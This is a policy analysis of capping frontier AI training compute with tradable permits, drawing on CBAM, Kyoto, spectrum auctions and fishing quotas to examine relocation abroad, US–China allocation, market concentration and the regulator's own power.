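Exporters can lower the CBAM charge without cutting their total emissions. Neder (2026) estimates in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the charge on Chinese exporters' goods would reach €1.385 billion a year by 2034 if their emissions matched the Chinese average. If China sent its cleanest goods to Europe and sold the rest elsewhere, the charge would fall to €303 million. This would be easy for steel, because the flat steel that CBAM covers is 0.8% of what China makes, and one new low-carbon plant could supply almost all of it.

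### Why a training run moves more easily

A developer can send a finished model anywhere at almost no cost. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 40 minutes. Customers also don't need to be near the chips that trained the model.

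Permits would also be a much larger share of the cost than they were for steel. At the $50 million per 10^25 FLOP assumed earlier, permits for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $500 million, while the compute costs between $120 million and $560 million. A developer that could avoid the permits by training abroad would save money even if compute there cost 50% more. Free permits would do less to keep training from moving than they did for steel, because a developer could train abroad and sell its permits at home, unless the regulator took them back.

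A shortage of chips abroad would slow developers that tried to move. Epoch AI's figures put about 18% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, outside the United States and China. One run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 1.4% of that for three months, so a developer could move a single run quickly. Moving all its research would be much harder. If half of Google DeepMind's 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents did R&D, moving that work would take about 14–35% of all the compute outside the two countries, most of which is already in use. Developers would therefore move work abroad more slowly under a cap on total R&D compute than under a ceiling on single runs.

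The Gulf states could loosen this constraint. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI joined the project to build the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also plans several gigawatts. These countries offer cheap energy, government money and quick approvals. At about a kilowatt per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned power.

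The simplest remedy is to apply the cap to companies as well as places. An American developer would then need permits for training in Abu Dhabi, as it would in Texas. It could avoid the cap only by becoming a foreign company, which would mean moving its managers, researchers and models abroad. The government could restrict the export of the models. American developers also depend heavily on American cloud companies, which would have to report what they host abroad. This would probably stop most relocation by existing developers, but it would not limit foreign rivals.

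### Training in South-East Asia

Chinese developers have already shown that training can move. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly restricted where chips could go, not who could use them. In China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), a fund manager gives the example of a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, without breaking any rule.

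Data centre workers told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies now train models abroad and run them at home. According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, contracted data centre capacity in Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Much of that capacity serves other customers or purposes, but a frontier training run would need only a small part of it.

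Individual cases are harder to confirm. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

These companies went abroad because they could not get enough good chips at home, not to avoid a cap. But they show that a developer can run large training jobs from another country when it has a strong reason to. They also reacted quickly to the threat of new rules. In November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that several were trying to reserve chips abroad before Washington restricted remote use. Developers could do the same if a government announced a training cap long before it took effect.

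The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). They also need one to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

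The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 25% utilisation, that many chips would need about 17 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP but two months for 10^24. The rule could therefore stop frontier runs while allowing many experiments. A Chinese company could also rent chips from several unconnected data centres, because the rule adds up the computing power only of sites that work together.

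Host countries have a lot to lose from such rules. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister nevertheless told operators to comply. The US has this influence because the data centres need American chips, and it will have less if Chinese chips become good enough to replace them.

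### Keeping out models trained without permits

The closest AI equivalent of CBAM would require anyone who sells a model in the capped country to pay for the compute that trained it. A foreign developer would pay $500 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP if it expected to earn more than that from the market. This would put domestic and foreign developers on equal terms, but it would not limit foreign training. The EU sells as many CBAM certificates as importers need, so the certificates put a price on foreign emissions without capping them. The regulator could cap the total compute used to train models sold in the country only by making foreign developers buy permits from the same fixed supply as domestic ones.

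The regulator would also need to know how much compute went into a model, and it could not inspect a foreign data centre without permission. The EU uses default values when importers lack reliable data on emissions. For a language model, a default for pretraining could be:

compute = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would need three permits. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments, so the regulator would have to add a generous margin. A developer that had used less could open its records to an auditor to get a lower figure.

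Developers could get around this the way steel exporters can. In the capped country, a company might sell a small model that has permits, and keep its largest model for other markets or its own research. It could also distil the large model into a small one and pay only for the small one's training.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap because there may be no seller to charge. The best of them are Chinese. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao 2026) reports that Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led open-source AI network for developing countries in September. A government could forbid cloud companies from hosting models trained without a permit, but its own businesses would lose a cheap product and people elsewhere could still use it. Losing customers also wouldn't deter a developer that works for an army. Denying market access would therefore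 do more to protect domestic developers from unfair competition than to protect the public from a dangerous model.

Denying chips is more promising because it prevents the training itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency certifies that they regulate frontier AI properly. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

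A ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement would not remove the chips they had already bought, and smugglers could bring in more. The larger problem is China, which makes its own chips and has good reason to make better ones if others refuse to sell. A ban would work best against countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which might otherwise host training for everyone else.

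### Kyoto's surplus permits

If several countries agree on a cap, they have to divide it. The Kyoto Protocol did this for greenhouse gases from 2008 to 2012, giving each participating industrial country a limit and letting governments trade permits. Russia and Ukraine received limits equal to their emissions in 1990, just before their economies collapsed. Their emissions then fell far below those limits without any climate policy, leaving them with surplus permits for billions of tonnes. Countries such as Japan bought some of these, which let them emit more without the sellers having to emit less.

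Surplus permits also weakened supervision. Companies could earn credits by cutting emissions in projects abroad, and the host country had to give up one of its own permits for each credit. A host with a huge surplus lost nothing by approving bogus projects. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) found that most of these credits were of doubtful quality and estimated that the credits had allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions.

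Negotiators setting compute caps could make the same mistake. Suppose that without a cap the United States would use 80 units of R&D compute, China 30 and everyone else 5, a total of 115. To win support, negotiators allow the United States 70 units, China 30 and the others 40. If countries can't trade, they use 105 units, because the others leave 35 unused. If they can trade, American companies buy 10 of the spare units and the world uses 115, as if there were no cap. Trade between countries is safe only if their caps add up to less than they would use without them.

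International caps can be fragile. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when its emissions were far above its limit.

### Country quotas for chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set country quotas for chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while countries such as China and Russia could buy almost nothing. Most other countries had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, though small orders did not count towards it and approved companies could import more. The basic quota was just about enough to complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months.

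The quotas limited hardware, so they would not have restricted training in the United States. But they would have made it harder for a developer to move from a country that capped training to one with a chip quota, at least until better algorithms let developers do more with 50,000 chips. The quotas were politically weak because they treated friendly countries unequally, applying to Switzerland and Poland but not to Germany.

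The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, 48 hours before it would have applied, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company. The administration said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS announced a replacement but issued no worldwide quota system. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the old one and targets particular customers and routes.

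Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). A quota limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to American users (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could ship up to 500,000 to China, enough for nine runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Because the quota grows with American sales, it limits China's shipments relative to America's but does not limit the total.

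### How much for America, how much for China?

A shared cap on training would have to settle the ratio openly. Suppose the United States and China agree on 100 units a year at a price of $50 million each, and companies in the two countries would use them in proportion to their present computing capacity, 88 to 12:

| Basis for the shares | United States | China | American purchases from China |
|---|---|---|---|
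| Existing capacity | 88 units | 12 units | None |
| Equal shares | 50 units | 50 units | 38 units, $1.9 billion |
| Population | 20 units | 80 units | 68 units, $3.4 billion |

The case for allocating permits by existing capacity is that it disrupts the least and requires no payments between rivals. China would object that its capacity is small partly because the United States won't sell it chips. The argument for allocating them by population is that each person has an equal claim to a technology that affects everyone. Applied worldwide, that rule would give the United States about 4% of the permits and India about 18%, and Congress would be very unlikely to accept it.

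Even the table's $3.4 billion is small compared with what frontier developers spend on compute. The bigger problem is that American developers would depend on a rival, China, for most of their permits. If China refused to sell, the United States would have only 20 units. Economists have found that the initial allocation does not affect who ends up using the permits, but this assumes that holders sell to the highest bidder. Governments in a strategic contest may not do so.

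Equal shares are perhaps the most realistic basis for a lasting deal, since neither side would have to accept a lower status in writing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Negotiators could also start near existing capacity and move towards equality over several years, though the United States would then have to agree in advance to give up its lead.

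They would also need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how each country could destroy the other's compute but gives no procedure for deciding which training to allow. It also argues that China leads in so many other industries that it may see no need for a deal. The AI Futures Project replied that even an agreement without fixed procedures would improve on the present, and that the country that is falling behind has more reason to want one. The reply is fair, but a permit scheme needs more structure than this because somebody has to set the total every year.

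### Acting alone

Without a deal, an American cap would let China catch up, but it would also slow China down by leaving it less to copy. A simple calculation can weigh the two effects. Let L be the American lead in months, c the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, and s the American pace, where 1 is full speed. If China now moves as fast as the United States, its pace after an American slowdown is:

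Chinese pace = (1 − c) + c × s

The lead then shrinks by (1 − c) × (1 − s) months each month, while the United States gives up 1 − s months of progress. By the time China draws level, the cap has delayed American progress by:

delay = L ÷ (1 − c)

The AI Futures Project's estimates are roughly consistent with a lead of six months and a c of one half, which give a delay of 12 months. If nothing came from copying, the delay would be only six months. The American pace drops out of the formula, so a gentler cap makes the lead last longer without increasing the total delay. A complete halt uses up the lead in 12 months. A slowdown to a third of full speed uses it up in 18 months, during which the United States makes six months' worth of progress, so the delay is again 12 months.

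The calculation is crude, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time after a halt, and a lead of a few months may matter far more once AI systems do most of the research. Still, it suggests that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, and only if it gave up its whole lead.

Better security could make it easier for American companies to slow down without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a race might give China the most powerful models soon after American companies build them. If better security halved the amount China learns by copying while American companies continued at full speed, China would make nine months of progress a year, and the American lead would grow by three months a year.

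The group also argues that China might adopt similar limits, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. A regulator that sold permits every quarter could allow this by selling more once Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. It would have to act early, because new training runs take months and outsiders may not know how good China's unreleased models are. It would also need its own tests of Chinese models, since American developers would gain more permits by exaggerating how close China was.

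## Would a few companies end up holding the permits?

A few companies already control most of the compute that training permits would ration. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s.

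Frontier developers use less than these figures suggest, because the owners also rent chips to other customers and use them to recommend videos and target advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of the five largest developers at under half of the world's total. Among those five, however, compute is concentrated by the standards of competition law. Regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares:

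index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

In the earlier grandfathering example, shares run from 28% for OpenAI down to 10% for SpaceXAI. These shares give an index of about 2,200, roughly the same as for four or five companies with equal shares. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

The leaders may pull further ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80% within five years if their compute kept growing a third faster than everyone's. That is an illustration rather than a forecast, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

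The number of developers who would want permits depends on where the cap starts. By June 2025, more than 30 models had been trained with over 10^25 FLOP, each at a cost of tens of millions of dollars (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Models*). Far fewer companies can afford the largest runs, and the cost of the most expensive one has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that rising costs could leave an oligopoly at the frontier, while the cost of matching any given model would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

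### What permits would add

Today a newcomer with enough money can rent chips, and chipmakers can produce more. Under a binding cap, any compute a newcomer uses has to come out of another company's share. A $50 million permit would also raise the cost of 10^25 FLOP of research from $12–56 million to $62–106 million. An incumbent that got its permit free gives up the same $50 million by using the permit instead of selling it, but it doesn't have to raise the cash.

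A cap would also hold back the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic could not keep expanding their research faster than everyone else unless they bought permits from rivals, and a regulator could see and block such purchases. Permits could therefore increase or reduce concentration in the industry, depending on the rules for holding them.

### Moving the permit price

In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, Hahn (1984) analysed how a single large firm could exploit a permit market. In the earlier example, Lab A valued its next unit of compute at $(120 − q) million and Lab B at $(80 − q) million, with a cap of 100 units. Suppose many small developers replace Lab B, with the same total demand, and each is too small to affect the price. In a competitive market, Lab A would still use 70 units, at $50 million each.

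If Lab A starts with 40 permits, it needs 30 more. But each extra permit it buys raises the price of the others, so it does best to buy only 20. If it starts with all 100, it sells 20 instead of 30 to keep the price high.

| Permits Lab A starts with | What it does | Units it uses | Price | Loss from misallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Buys 20 | 60 | $40 million | $100 million |
| 70 | Nothing | 70 | $50 million | None |
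| 100 | Sells 20 | 80 | $60 million | $100 million |

Lab A will try to move the permit price unless it starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. A regulator that knew this number could assign the permits directly and would have little need for a market.

Price manipulation wastes money, but it does not weaken the cap, because developers still use 100 units in every row. When Lab A is a buyer, manipulation even leaves the small developers with more compute. Large sellers are more of a problem, especially if firms can bank permits. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009), a survey of this research, gives an example in which one firm starts with the whole stock of bankable permits and raises the initial price by 55% and total costs by 28%. A large firm that starts with none of the stock lowers the initial price by only about 4%, because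 small holders know it will have to buy more later, so they wait for a better offer. This is a good reason not to give the leading developer a large supply of free, long-lived permits.

### Raising rivals' costs

Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, considered a large firm that also competes with the other permit users for customers. Such a firm gains when permits become scarce for its rivals, because their costs rise and they sell less.

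Suppose every unit of compute the small developers lose brings Lab A an extra $15 million in profit from customers who switch to it. If Lab A starts with all 100 permits, it now sells only 15. The price rises to $65 million and the loss from misallocation grows from $100 million to $225 million. If it starts with 40 permits, it buys 25 instead of 20, and the loss falls to $25 million, because its wish to hurt its rivals partly cancels its wish to keep the price down. But if each unit brought in $45 million, it would buy 35, more than in a competitive market. None of these figures includes the harm to AI customers from having worse models to choose from.

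Exclusion is the greater worry in AI because nearly all the permit buyers would be competitors. A power company gains nothing when a cement works pays more to emit carbon dioxide. Frontier developers sell similar chatbots and coding tools to the same customers, so each gains directly when another can't train a model.

Companies might even agree to let one of them hold all the permits. von der Fehr (1993), in *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction*, shows that two competitors can earn the most in total when one of them owns all the permits, so one can profit by buying the other out. High profits after a merger usually attract new firms, but newcomers can't enter if the merged firm also holds all the permits. The result requires that firms can't operate profitably without permits, that their products are close substitutes and that splitting production between two firms saves nothing.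 The first condition would hold for frontier training. The second holds fairly well, though if products differ enough, the two firms earn more by staying separate.

Real permit markets provide less evidence of abuse than the theory might suggest. Four companies received 43% of the American sulphur dioxide permits for 1995–99, and Montero reports that two studies found no sign that these companies manipulated the market. The evidence is more troubling in Los Angeles, where power companies held nearly a quarter of the nitrogen oxide permits. Kolstad and Wolak found that these companies used unusually expensive permits to justify higher electricity prices during the crisis of 2000–01.

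A regulator would also have trouble proving exclusion. In one of Montero's examples, a large firm with market power over both permits and products trades no permits, just as it would under perfect competition, yet permit and product prices are both too high. Inspectors would need to check what developers charge for AI as well as their permit trades.

### Thirty years of spectrum limits

A limit that applies only on auction day does little for competition ten years later. Before its main mobile-phone auctions of the 1990s, the FCC limited each carrier to 45 MHz in any area. Carriers that already had 25 MHz could not buy a new 30 MHz licence in their own area, but they could buy one in the next region, as Cramton and colleagues describe. The limit helped to bring in new competitors. The FCC abolished it in 2003 and has since judged deals one by one. Mergers have reduced six national carriers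 to three large ones. The FCC also sold two satellite radio licences to separate companies and then let the companies merge. Six companies won 3G licences in Germany and six in Austria, but only four survived in each country.

Reserving licences for newcomers guarantees that at least one newcomer wins. Canada set aside part of the spectrum in its 2008 auction, and every area got at least one new carrier. The government barred the winners from selling those licences to the three biggest carriers for five years. But Telus bought one of the new companies in 2013, and Rogers bought another in 2015.

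Cramton and colleagues think the discounts that small businesses received in American licence auctions did little for competition. Larger telecoms companies financed some of the small bidders, and critics regarded those bidders as fronts. In one early auction, the small firms bid so hard against each other that they paid slightly more after the discount than other firms paid without one. The most expensive dispute followed the sale that ended in January 2015, in which two small companies bid $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in discounts, although the television company Dish owned 85% of each. The FCC refused the discounts, and the companies gave up many of the licences, which the FCC resold in June 2026.

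Dish began collecting mobile licences in 2008 but didn't open its own 5G network until 2022. The FCC set deadlines for building the network but extended several of them. The network attracted few customers. Dish became part of EchoStar in 2023, and in May 2025 the FCC's chairman began to question whether EchoStar was using its frequencies properly. By September EchoStar had agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion.

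EchoStar profited from waiting, but the delay hurt phone users, who got neither full use of the frequencies nor a strong fourth carrier. The FCC was probably too patient. But when it applied pressure, much of the spectrum went to one of the three incumbents. A rule against hoarding can therefore increase concentration if it does not also restrict who may buy.

### Fishing quotas

Iceland made its fishing quotas fully tradable in 1991. The share held by the ten largest companies rose from about a quarter to about half over the next 20 years or so. Much of this consolidation was useful, since the country had too many boats and fewer could catch the same fish more cheaply. But some villages lost their quotas, and with them most of their jobs.

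Icelandic law now limits a group of related companies to 12% of the total value of quotas, with separate limits for each main species. How the law defines "related" matters as much as the percentage. In 2021 Brim, one of the largest fishing companies, went over the limit and sold some of its quota to its own biggest shareholder. The two companies did not count as related because the shareholder did not own a majority of Brim.

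New Zealand is more permissive and lets one company hold 35% or 45% of the quota for many species. Under a 1992 settlement, it also gives Māori 20% of the quota for each species it adds to the system, with restrictions on selling that quota to outsiders.

Concentrated ownership of permits is less harmful in fisheries than it would be in AI. Icelandic companies sell cod on a world market, so a company with 12% of the quota can do little to raise the price. A developer with a large share of the training permits could have much more influence over the price of AI.

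### Rules for holding training permits

The most important rule would be a limit on the share of permits each developer can hold. A 30% limit would guarantee at least four holders and would not force any of the five largest developers to shrink. A 25% limit would require small cuts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cramton and colleagues mention another option, limiting the sum of the squares of developers' percentage shares. With a ceiling of 2,500, one developer could hold 40% if four others had 15% each, but not if two others had 30% each.

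Any such limit has to count companies that influence each other as one group. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute. If the regulator grouped the two, they would hold 45% of the permits in the grandfathering example. Treating every investor as an owner would go too far, but grouping companies only when one owns at least 50% of the other would repeat Iceland's mistake.

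Permits that expire after a year would prevent hoarding on EchoStar's scale, but a developer could still buy permits each year and leave them unused. The refunds suggested earlier for unused permits would make this cheap. Keeping 20 permits from rivals would cost $1 billion without refunds, but with full refunds it would cost only the interest on that money, or $80 million at 8%. The regulator could solve most of this problem by refunding only permits that developers return early enough for it to offer to others.

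A reserved share for newcomers, universities and public-interest projects is worth having, but it would raise the price for other developers. If the regulator set aside 10 of the 100 units for developers that would otherwise have bought none, Lab A and Lab B would compete for 90, and the price would rise from $50 million to $55 million. Recipients should face the same safety tests as everyone else, since a newcomer may well be less careful than an incumbent. They should also have to return permits they don't need instead of selling them, or the scheme will attract speculators like those who entered the FCC's lotteries.

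Small quarterly auctions would help newcomers because a company that lost one auction could try again three months later, and a firm that wanted to corner the supply would have to keep winning. But investors may not back a developer that doesn't know whether it can train next year. The regulator could sell perhaps half of the permits a year ahead and the rest each quarter. A few regular bidders could still learn to share the permits among themselves.

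Montero describes an auction that deals with price manipulation. It works like the second-price rule for many units described earlier, except that all bidders first pay the same price per permit and then get a rebate. A bidder acting alone does best to bid honestly. If several collude, one of them bids for the whole group and they divide the permits afterwards, but the permits still go to the firms that value them most. But the auction would not prevent exclusion, because Lab A's honest bid would include the profit it makes when a rival can't train. The auction would also need a limit on holdings.

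Compulsory resale is the most forceful remedy. Each holder could be required to name a price at which it must sell to any qualified buyer, and to pay 10% of that price as a fee. A developer that named $200 million for a permit worth $60 million, to keep it from rivals, would pay $20 million instead of $6 million. Permits already committed to a training run would need an exemption, or a competitor could halt the run by buying them. The largest holders should not be allowed to buy. This system seems too complicated for the first version of a scheme, but the regulator should at least have the power to order a sale when a developer repeatedly leaves permits unused.

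Merger control has to cover permits too. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals if the AI boom ends in a crash. A bankrupt developer's permits would be among the first assets those companies would want to acquire.

### Are fewer developers safer?

Some people would welcome concentration. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as more actors can break an agreement. Developers may also race less if there are fewer of them. In Gan's model of three labs, the race for a commercial prize caused much of the extra risk.

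The cost of oversight is a weak argument for having two developers instead of six. If inspecting one developer costs $50 million a year, four more would add $200 million, a small part of the $5 billion that permits bring in at the example's prices. The argument is much stronger against a cap so low that hundreds of organisations need permits.

The argument that fewer companies would race less is better, but a cap already removes part of the problem. When the total is fixed, a developer can't respond to a rival's expansion by ordering more chips. It can still cut corners on safety, and having fewer rivals would reduce that temptation.

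However, a single developer with all 100 units could put them into one training run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's. Regulators would have no other company's safety work to compare with that developer's, and would find it hard to suspend the only supplier of a technology the economy depends on. The developer might also become powerful enough to choose its regulators. Four to six developers under a 30% limit seems a reasonable compromise, though this is an untested judgement.

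### The power of whoever sets the cap

Limits on companies do not restrain the government, which would gain much power over the industry. If it cut the cap from 100 units to 90, each permit's price would rise by $5 million, so anyone who learned of the cut in advance and bought ten permits would make $50 million. Officials would also decide which companies count as related, who qualifies for the reserved share and how dangerous each developer's models are. A government could use any of these decisions to reward a friendly company or punish a critic.

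EchoStar's case suggests how this might look. SpaceX told the FCC that EchoStar was barely using some of its frequencies, the FCC opened its inquiry, and SpaceX then bought those frequencies. President Trump reportedly urged both EchoStar and the FCC's chairman to reach a deal. The FCC had good reasons to act, since EchoStar had held valuable spectrum for years. But outsiders could not easily tell how much those reasons explained the outcome.

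Money creates another bias. In the example, a cap of Q units raises, in millions of dollars:

revenue = Q × (100 − Q ÷ 2)

A cap of 100 units raises $5 billion a year, while a cap of 60 or 140 raises $4.2 billion. A finance ministry would therefore prefer 100 units regardless of the safety evidence. If tests showed that 60 was the safe level, moving to it would cost the budget $800 million a year, and a complete pause would cost all $5 billion. The pressure against lowering the cap would be much greater under something like Plan A, where a pause in permit sales could stop payments of $45,000 to every American adult.

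Congress anticipated this problem with spectrum. Cramton and colleagues note that the 1993 law authorising auctions rules out maximising revenue as the goal, although governments often pursue it anyway. A law on training permits could go further by letting an agency whose budget does not depend on sales set the cap, and by paying the revenue into a fund that evens out good and bad years. The agency's heads should serve fixed terms, publish their reasons and announce changes to everyone at once, as central banks do with interest rates.

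Some critics of compute controls fear that a government with authority over all AI chips could use it to stay in power permanently. The danger depends heavily on the scheme's scope. Inspectors who may examine research at five companies have far less power than an agency that can switch off any chip in the country, which is another reason to prefer permits for R&D compute to permits for hardware. The cap should also apply to the government's own training, including military projects. Otherwise the state could hold every company to its limit while building the most capable model itself.
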